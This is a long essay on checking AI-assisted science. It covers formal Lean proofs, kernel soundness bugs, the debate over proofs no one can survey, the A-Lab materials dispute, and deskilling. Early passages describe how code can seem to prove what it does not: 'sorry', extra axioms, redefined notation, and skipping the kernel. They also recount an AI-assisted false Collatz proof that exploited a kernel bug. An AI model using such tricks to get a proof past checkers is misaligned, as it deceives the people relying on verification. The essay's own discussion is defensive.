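A successful check of the final theorem also doesn't show that the intermediate results in the code match the published ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) counts 29,500 intermediate theorems. Asher used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the papers behind them, and found that some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions. None of the differences revealed a mathematical error. But anyone who wants to use one of these results elsewhere has to read its statement, as they would for the main theorem.

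Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean has a command called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof, and an author can declare any claim to be a new axiom. Users can find both by having Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, since a normal proof relies on at most three standard ones. Other tricks are harder to see. Code can redefine notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to, or add a theorem to the project without having the kernel check it.

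Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. It recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. A person first writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the proof from tampering with the computer. It then confirms that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The person still has to get the trusted file right, including every definition it uses.

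### What if the kernel is wrong?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and it was accepted by the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. But it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

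*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from de Moura's account of the bug. Lean users can define a new kind of object by listing the ways to build one. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by another list. When one such definition appeared inside another, the kernel generated an auxiliary definition. An ingredient that the original definition never used could drop out at this stage. The kernel then never checked it, so somebody could put nonsense there.

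Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz code to a small proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that is false by definition. Accepting such a proof is the worst way a kernel can fail, because every statement then becomes provable, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Nobody was likely to trigger the bug by accident. Normal Lean code goes through an earlier check that would have rejected the invalid definition, so the exploit had to send the definition straight to the kernel. But AI systems are good at finding ways around such checks. A few days earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes.

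One protection is to run the proof through an independent checker, a separately written program that repeats the kernel's job. Nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean at the time, did not have the same bug. But a week-old copy of it also accepted Kumar's code, which exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developer had just fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

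In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is skeptical of independent checkers. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compares using them to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. Paulson would rather keep the kernel simple and build features such as recursive functions outside it from a few basic principles, so that mistakes in those features can't lead to contradictions.

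De Moura concluded instead that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. The Collatz case supports de Moura more than Paulson, since keeping nanoda up to date would have stopped it. Lean's release notes also describe kernel bugs that could affect comparator unless users ran an external checker as well. But a smaller kernel would help too, and a second checker adds little if its code is copied from the first. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the code from the kernel.

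*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, and proved that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Because the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might have bugs, Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language.

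These additions make it much harder for a false proof to pass, at least for projects of moderate size. In October, de Moura wrote that external checking did not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. When several up-to-date kernels have accepted a proof, any remaining error is more likely to be in the statement or the definitions than in the logic.

### Five pages or 17 million lines

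Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming a space that generalise rotating and stretching. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every such operator maps some smaller subspace into itself, because there is always a line whose points it only multiplies by a number. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. A Claude model found an operator for which it does not hold.

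The paper came with a Lean version of the proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three proof-checking kernels accepted it and that the formal statement matches the original problem. The auditors checked that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a proof about those could have been valid without solving the problem.

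A specialist can also read five pages directly, as Anthropic's researchers did. A reader can see which steps are difficult and why the operator has no invariant subspace, and can try the same construction elsewhere. Human readers are also a useful backup for the kernels, because they are unlikely to miss an error for the same reason as a buggy type checker.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very different case. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In late November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had written with Claude. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Alpöge didn't publish a readable paper with it. He first said one would run to over 250,000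 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and put the length at 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At 20 pages a day, reading 60,000 pages would take more than eight years.

People could still verify the 17.4-million-line proof. Mathlib already contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to search the code to find out what it proved. Six checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understood it, but that he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo has since written an outline that gives mathematicians some idea of the strategy, but as of the end of November, nobody could explain why the whole argument works.

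People can check in minutes what the theorem states, but they can't follow the proof. The question of whether that matters is older than AI.

### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They showed that any counterexample must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and no person could have repeated all of it by hand.

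In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a new kind of mathematics. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and confirm each step. Nobody had done this for the four-colour theorem, so anyone who believed it had to rely on evidence that the program was correct and the machine had worked properly. That evidence comes from experience, as it does in physics. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof, not that people should reject the theorem.

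Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with one extraordinary genius, Simon. After proving many results in the usual way, Simon begins to announce others, saying that he has checked them himself, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer had the same logical form, though people had better grounds for trusting computers.

Other philosophers replied almost two years later. In *Computer Proof* (1980), Paul Teller argued that a proof does not have to be surveyable to be a proof. Surveying is one way for people to find out whether a proof is correct, and using a computer is another. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary mathematics already depended on experience, since anyone who accepts the result of a long hand calculation assumes that the person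 who did it was competent and made no mistakes.

Formal verification has since removed much of the practical worry. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, so people no longer have to trust a program written for that one problem. They can rely instead on a proof checker's kernel that has checked a great deal of other mathematics. This fits Teller's view that computers are one more way to check a proof, though it doesn't make the proof any easier to survey.

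People also understood Appel and Haken's proof better than they understand some of the new ones. Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves and could explain why checking the arrangements would settle the question. The computer handled cases that were tedious, but a person could understand them one at a time. With the Riemann proof, people are still trying to work out the main ideas. Accepting it is much closer to taking someone's word for it, except that a kernel has to check every step.

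### Is a correct proof enough?

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that mathematicians want more from solving problems than they usually admit. Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repeatedly adds what it leaves out, ending with five stages. First, someone must find a proof, and second, someone must verify it. Third, the authors must explain it so other mathematicians can understand it. Fourth, the community must digest the result, accept it and use it in other work. Fifth, the result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn from textbooks, usually in a more general form and with a better proof than the original.

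In the past, progress at one stage usually helped with the others, because people who found a proof normally understood it and could explain it. AI has greatly sped up finding and verifying proofs, but digesting and accepting them depends on people. Tao therefore expects proofs to pile up at each later stage, for the same reason that hypotheses pile up waiting for laboratories to test them.

Better writing by AI systems would help explain proofs, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. When people write up an argument, they tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. If an AI system presents the routine and hard steps with equal ease, the text may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

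Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. Tao wrote in the August essay that such a proof of a major result might appear soon. The Riemann proof that arrived three months later is incomplete by this standard.

Some of the people who know Lean best have similar concerns. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. They report that after the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on that formalisation tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem,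 so confirming it added very little.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each of the results it released, and Friedman is troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the same day, before mathematicians could study the solutions. He says he does not know that such a result is true until he has worked through it and convinced himself.

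Friedman argues that mathematicians come to understand a claim by doubting it. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Someone who doubts this and tries to picture a line that crosses three times will fail, and in failing will see why the claim is true. Lean can check every step of a proof far more thoroughly than a person can, but the person who receives its certificate has not learned anything by doubting the proof.

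This is too strict a standard for knowledge. Mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and very few of those who use the classification of finite simple groups have checked all of it. Friedman is more persuasive about what mathematicians lose if certificates replace the habit of working through arguments.

For Hales, what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. He has good reason to value machine checking. After he submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, a panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. A formal proof later settled the matter. The referees had understood the strategy well and still couldn't rule out a mistake, so understanding would not have been an adequate substitute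 for the formal proof.

Avigad and colleagues also give an example in which correctness mattered a great deal. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have solutions that become infinite after a finite time. Most of the written proof was incomprehensible. Mathematicians would have had little reason to believe it without the Lean version, which seems to leave little doubt that the result is correct.

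How much explanation a proof needs depends on how it will be used. A cryptographer who relies on a theorem about prime numbers mainly needs it to be true, so a correct statement and several working kernels are better than a proof read by a few referees. A mathematician who hopes to adapt the argument to another problem needs to know why it works. The human part of formal verification also depends on this kind of understanding. Mathematicians who have spent years proving things about certain groups are best able to tell whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe those groups correctly.

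## Can a laboratory that runs itself check its own experiments?

A competent reader can check a proof from the text alone, but checking an experiment usually means repeating it, which takes skills that the original scientists may not have written down. In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software decides what to try next. This could make experiments easier to repeat, because code specifies what the robots do. But software also judges whether each experiment worked, and a mistake in that judgement can affect every result.

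### Why written instructions were not enough to build a laser

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but can't fully put into words.

The sociologist Harry Collins found that laboratory scientists depend heavily on knowledge that is missing from written sources. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. It was not especially difficult to build, and somebody who had already built the simple version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser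 from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody who came from one.

Even the people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which a second laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

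Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer information, and that a published article never contained enough for a rival to copy the work. Fuller reports would therefore have helped. One later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory first phoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied Russian measurements of sapphire crystals that Western laboratories had struggled for years to repeat. He concluded that personal contact was important, but that a small addition to experimental reports could also make findings easier to reproduce.

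### How do scientists know that an experiment has worked?

Everyone could at least agree on whether a TEA laser was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Scientists who are looking for a new effect may have no such test. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argues that they can then end up in a circle, which he calls the experimenter's regress:

1. To find out whether an effect exists, scientists need an experiment good enough to detect it.
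2. Experiments take skill, some of it tacit, so a scientist can follow the published method and still do the experiment badly.
3. The usual sign of a good experiment is that it gives the right result.
4. When the effect is new, nobody knows the right result until somebody has done a good experiment.

If two laboratories disagree, each can therefore claim that the other did the experiment badly. A third laboratory can repeat the experiment, but whichever laboratory its result contradicts can make the same complaint about the third.

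Collins's main example is a dispute over gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them. His detectors were large aluminium bars that should vibrate when a wave passed, and he looked for signals that appeared in two distant bars at once. He reported about 1,000 times as many as physicists expected from the theory. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either those groups had built poor detectors or something was wrong with Weber's, depending on whether the waves he reported were real.

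In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argued that physicists had good ways out of this circle. The most important was calibration, which means testing an instrument on something already known. According to Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. With Weber's method of analysis, neither he nor his critics could detect such pulses. Six experiments failed to find his waves. The groups swapped data and computer programs to check each other's work, and the critics still found nothing when they analysed their own data in Weber's preferred way.

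They also found that a programming error had produced false matches between Weber's detectors, and that he had once reported simultaneous signals in two sets of recordings made four hours apart.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes calibration and other strategies, such as observing the same thing with instruments that work in different ways. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of dense dots that biologists see in cells through several different kinds of microscope. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if all the microscopes produced the same false dots. Such strategies undermine the third premise because they let scientists judge an experiment without first knowing its correct result.

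Collins answers that calibration also requires judgement. A test pulse stands in for a gravitational wave, and people can dispute whether it is similar enough. Weber believed that real waves lasted longer than his critics assumed, so he could have rejected short pulses as a fair test. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) argues that many of the negative results were ambiguous because they could have reflected a lack of skill. In Collins's account, the dispute ended after the physicist Richard Garwin published a flatly negative verdict and others followed. Collins denies that this makes the critics irrational or replication impossible. Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is unusual, because in most experiments it is clear whether a test signal is a good substitute for the real one.

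Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's, mainly because of the four-hour error. Anyone can see that signals hours apart are not simultaneous without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. But physicists had no procedure for determining which of the remaining doubts were reasonable, and Collins is right that they had to decide this among themselves. By 2016 Franklin and Collins were writing together and agreed that whether results are accepted depends partly on social factors, although they still disagreed about what had persuaded the physicists.

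### How an autonomous laboratory works

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders, such as possible battery materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 353 experiments that the lab carried out over 17 days.

The researchers began with a list of target compounds from the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures and their computed properties. Calculations predicted that these compounds would be stable or almost stable. For each target, a model trained on recipes from more than 24,000 publications proposed up to five sets of starting powders, based on how chemists had made similar compounds. A second model chose the temperature.

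Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. A neural network estimated which compounds were in the sample and in what proportions. Another program checked the estimate by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its predicted pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

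If the target made up more than half of the product, the software counted the synthesis as a success and stopped. Otherwise it used the failed attempts to plan the next one. For example, the first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate produced two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The software found a route through a different intermediate, which raised the yield by about 70%.

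### The dispute over the A-Lab's 41 new materials

The paper first appeared in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. Soon afterwards Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, pointed out serious problems with the paper on social media. He then worked on a full analysis with Leslie Schoop at Princeton University and other chemists. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presented that analysis, concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials.

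They looked most closely at 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of them, and several had more than one.

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
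| The compound was already in the standard database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common problem concerns the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, like the black and white squares on a chessboard. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same positions more or less at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to compute. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

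One target was an oxide of magnesium and nickel, Mg₃NiO₄, in which the two metals were supposed to occupy separate positions. This arrangement would produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern did not have one. It matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

Five other products were probably known relatives of the ancient pigment Naples yellow. In one of them, tin and antimony were supposed to alternate regularly. These elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical X-ray patterns. Even a perfect reading of the X-ray data could not have shown that this material was new.

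The critics did not have the original data files, so they reconstructed the patterns from published figures. They did not claim that their own fits were definitive.

Chemistry World (2024) reports that Palgrave judged the automated refinement to be at the level of a complete novice. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had responded in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could have refined the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

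*Nature* published the team's *Author Correction* in January 2026. The team removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The 36 confirmed successes are not the same 36 samples that the critics had examined most closely. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. The team also explained that they had intended "novel" to mean new to the software, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

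The correction contradicts the critics less than it appears to from the numbers. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partially disordered version of it. Mg₃NiO₄ therefore still counts as a success, although the team had to regrind and reheat the sample by hand to get it. The critics classify it as a known material. The two sides do disagree about samples where the critics found that the model hardly fitted the data. The reanalysis of those samples deserves some weight because *Nature* had reviewers assess it. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that the A-Lab can often make a compound of the intended composition and basic structure, but not the claim that it discovered dozens of materials.

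The interpretation of the X-ray patterns was the step that lacked an outside check. The robots had mixed and heated real powders, and the measurements were real. But the target and the structure that the software searched for both came from the Materials Project, so planning and interpretation relied on the same assumption that the atoms were ordered. An independent measurement might have exposed the problem, but the A-Lab had only X-ray diffraction. When the A-Lab mistakenly recorded a success, it also stopped trying to make that target, so no later experiment could correct the mistake.

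People examined some samples when the automated fit was poor, and in several cases they substituted a disordered version of the target. According to Leeman and colleagues, they did not consider whether that version was the known compound. In the later reanalysis, the team checked whether any known material could explain each pattern. Anyone can ask this about any claimed discovery before publication.

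It took more than two years to correct the results of 17 days of experiments. Outsiders could find the mistakes only because the authors had published the patterns and some chemists knew how to read them.

Robotic labs are more prone to this error when they make inorganic solids than when they make molecular compounds. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that when the composition of a molecular compound changes, its crystal structure usually changes in an obvious way. In inorganic solids, one element can replace another while the pattern stays almost the same. In the talk *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) warned that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. One of his examples was a tantalum chromium oxide that Microsoft's MatterGen system had proposed as new,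 but that turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

### Do robots make experiments easier to repeat?

Robots have one large advantage over people here. A chemist can write "mix thoroughly and heat", but somebody who programs a robot has to specify how. The A-Lab's robots spin the powders with ethanol and ten 5-millimetre balls for nine minutes, then heat them by 2°C a minute up to 300°C and by 15°C a minute after that. Another laboratory can follow these instructions without guessing. At present the researchers know only what went into the furnace and what came out, but the A-Lab is getting a furnace system that will track reactions as they happen, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

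Robots can also record failures, which scientists seldom publish. About 70% of the A-Lab's recipes did not produce their targets, and its records include all of these attempts. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI models lack tacit knowledge and knowledge of failures because they learn from published papers, which leave out both. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed reactions did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of new crystals.

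A sceptic may not need a laboratory to repeat an experiment. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company, builds robotic laboratories out of modular carts, and scientists can submit an experiment to its service online, get a cost estimate and have the robots run it. If the original experiment was done on such a system, a sceptic could order the same protocol again without spending months learning the craft, as Collins's laser builders did.

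But a log contains only what its designers thought to record. In the laser case, a list of every part would have helped people trace the difference to the transformer, but not to something nobody measured, such as humidity in the room. Robots also still need people who know their quirks. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix it from bed.

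Some errors may go undetected. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Chemspeed, 2026), written by the developers of the LIRA inspection system, reports that robots in most autonomous laboratories handle samples without real-time error detection. If a robot spills half a sample and nobody notices, the software may record a good recipe as a bad one. LIRA uses cameras and an AI model to catch such faults. Software can also check the instructions before the robot starts. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into robot instructions and reviews them for errors, but still needs expert supervision.

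Moving a protocol from one kind of robot to another is also hard. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists poor interoperability among the main limitations of early autonomous laboratories. An automated experiment is therefore easiest to repeat in a laboratory with the same equipment and software, where the same mistakes are also most likely to recur. This matters more as more laboratories use the same supplier's machines. In December 2025, for example, the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

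Suppose an autonomous laboratory tests 100 samples. Its robots spoil five of them at random, and its software misidentifies another 20 because it can't recognise disorder. A second laboratory with the same robots and software repeats all 100 tests. It will probably expose most of the five spoiled samples, because it is unlikely to spoil the same ones, but it will misidentify the same 20. The two laboratories would agree on about 90 samples, and more than a fifth of those shared answers would be wrong.

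A round robin, in which several laboratories run the same test and compare their results, can measure how much sites differ. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and their partners recently did one for catalysts. Selin Bac, the study's first author, warns in UCSB's *Round-Robin Catalysis* that inconsistent experimental data can make machine-learning models less reliable. A round robin of autonomous laboratories would be most informative if the sites used different robots and analysis software. If they all used the same ones, close agreement could show that the robots were consistent, but it would be weak evidence that their results were correct.

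### What if only another robot can repeat the result?

Some automated studies are already too large for people to repeat by hand. In 2026 an OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo's robots ran more than 36,000 reactions to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The team reported a cost 40% below a published benchmark. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. If a second robotic laboratory repeated a study this large and got a different answer, each side could blame the other's machines, as Weber and his critics blamed each other's detectors.

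Often nobody has to repeat the whole study to check its result. It may take 36,000 reactions to find a good recipe, but a person can test that recipe at an ordinary bench and see whether it works.

Such a test is worth doing even if the robots made no mistakes. If all 36,000 reactions were equally good and differed only through normally distributed random error, about 49 would still come out more than three standard deviations above the average. Particle physicists had a similar problem in the 1960s, when they plotted so many graphs that some were bound to show impressive bumps by chance, and they adopted a stricter threshold. Repeating the few best recipes several times is a simple way to find out which ones did well only by chance.

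Testing a winner doesn't help people check claims about the whole collection of experiments. Recursion uses its data to build maps of how cells work, and a pattern in such a map may be visible only across a huge number of images. People could repeat a random sample of the experiments by hand to estimate how often the robots were wrong. But a sample of a few hundred might be far too small to show whether a faint pattern was real.

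Franklin's strategies are more useful here. Researchers can calibrate an autonomous laboratory by giving it samples they have already identified and withholding the identities from the software. If somebody had put a known compound related to Naples yellow into the A-Lab's queue and the software had reported a new material, the team would have learned before publishing that the software's interpretation was unreliable. Weber's group similarly added false signals to its own data from time to time to check that the analysis would find them. Five hidden samples in every hundred would take up little of a robot's time.

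Collins's objection still has some force, because people can dispute whether a known sample is a fair substitute for something new. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers believed no crystal could have. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but it was correct, and he later won the Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have rejected the result. A laboratory could have passed every calibration test with the crystals known in 1981 and still missed Shechtman's discovery.

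A second kind of measurement would reduce this risk, and the A-Lab's developers suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Laboratories should also keep the raw data and have somebody look at the diffraction patterns that the software fits poorly. Palgrave and Schoop could do this for the A-Lab because they knew how to read the patterns, but chemists who train in laboratories where software analyzes every pattern may never learn how.

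## Do scientists lose the ability to check when AI does the work?

Some researchers call it "never-skilling" when people, like those chemists, never acquire a skill because software does the work. An experienced chemist who hands the work to software may instead lose the skill from lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Both are hard to notice while the software is available, because people can do good work with it whether or not they could do any of that work alone.

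Suppose a student scores 60% on a test of reading X-ray patterns, and 85% on a similar test with AI help. After a term of working with AI, she scores 65% on another test without it. A classmate who also began at 60% but practised without AI now scores 75%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines the change in a person's skill as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do without the tool before and after a period of using it. Here ΔK is 5 points for the student and 15 for her classmate. She has lost no skill, but she has learned 10 points less than she might have without AI, and her 85% score doesn't show this.

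In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available to some of them in the middle phase only. Predictions based on middle-phase results overestimated how well people who had used AI would do without it in the last phase, and slightly underestimated those who had not used it.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

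*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on in case something went wrong.

Designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than running it normally, but automation gives them less practice. An experienced operator who used to change a setting with a few smooth adjustments may overshoot after months of watching a screen, and then can't tell whether the swings on the display come from a fault or from clumsy handling.

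Knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a process only by working with it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

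Bainbridge thought that watching an automated system was also hard. Even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

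Some of this applies less well to science, because Bainbridge's operators had to keep up with a computer in real time, while a referee can take weeks, ask a colleague or test the result by a different method. But the argument about practice doesn't depend on speed. A statistician who spends five years approving AI-written scripts without writing any will have less recent experience of how scripts go wrong.

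Studies of pilots support part of the argument. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), cockpit automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but did more harm to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. These skills are closer than manual flying to the ones scientists need to check AI's work.

### What happened with earlier scientific software

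Between the 1970s and the 1990s, scientists handed statistical calculation to software packages such as SPSS and Stata. Zhang (2026) writes in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* that people still did the reasoning, interpretation and study design.

Researchers mainly lost practice in calculation. Somebody who works out a variance by hand handles every number and may notice an absurdly large one, while somebody who picks the test from a menu may see only the final result. In return, researchers could analyse thousands of observations with methods that would have been impractical on a desk calculator. There is little evidence on whether they became worse at judging statistics.

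Errors certainly occurred, but it is harder to show that statistics packages made them more common. *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology* (Nuijten et al., 2016) recomputed results published from 1985 to 2013. About half of the papers had at least one p-value (the number used to judge statistical significance) that didn't match the other figures reported with it. The error rate stayed level or fell over those years. Many psychologists already used statistics packages by 1985, so the study can't compare error rates before and after the packages arrived.

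A fault in the software can do more damage, because it affects everyone who uses the package. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested three popular packages for analysing brain scans. They took scans of healthy people at rest and divided them into groups at random, so any difference reported between the groups was a false alarm. The packages should have reported a difference about 5% of the time, but with some settings they did so up to 70% of the time. One package had contained a bug for 15 years. Users could run the packages without understanding the statistical assumptions involved, but the people who exposed the problem knew those assumptions well.

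Programs that scientists write for themselves get even less scrutiny. In 2006 Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist in California, began to retract five papers on protein structures because an in-house program had swapped two columns of data. The mistake came to light after a Swiss group published the structure of a related protein that looked very different. Mistakes can be even harder to spot in simulation codes, because scientists often use them to study things they can't observe directly and may not know what a correct result should look like.

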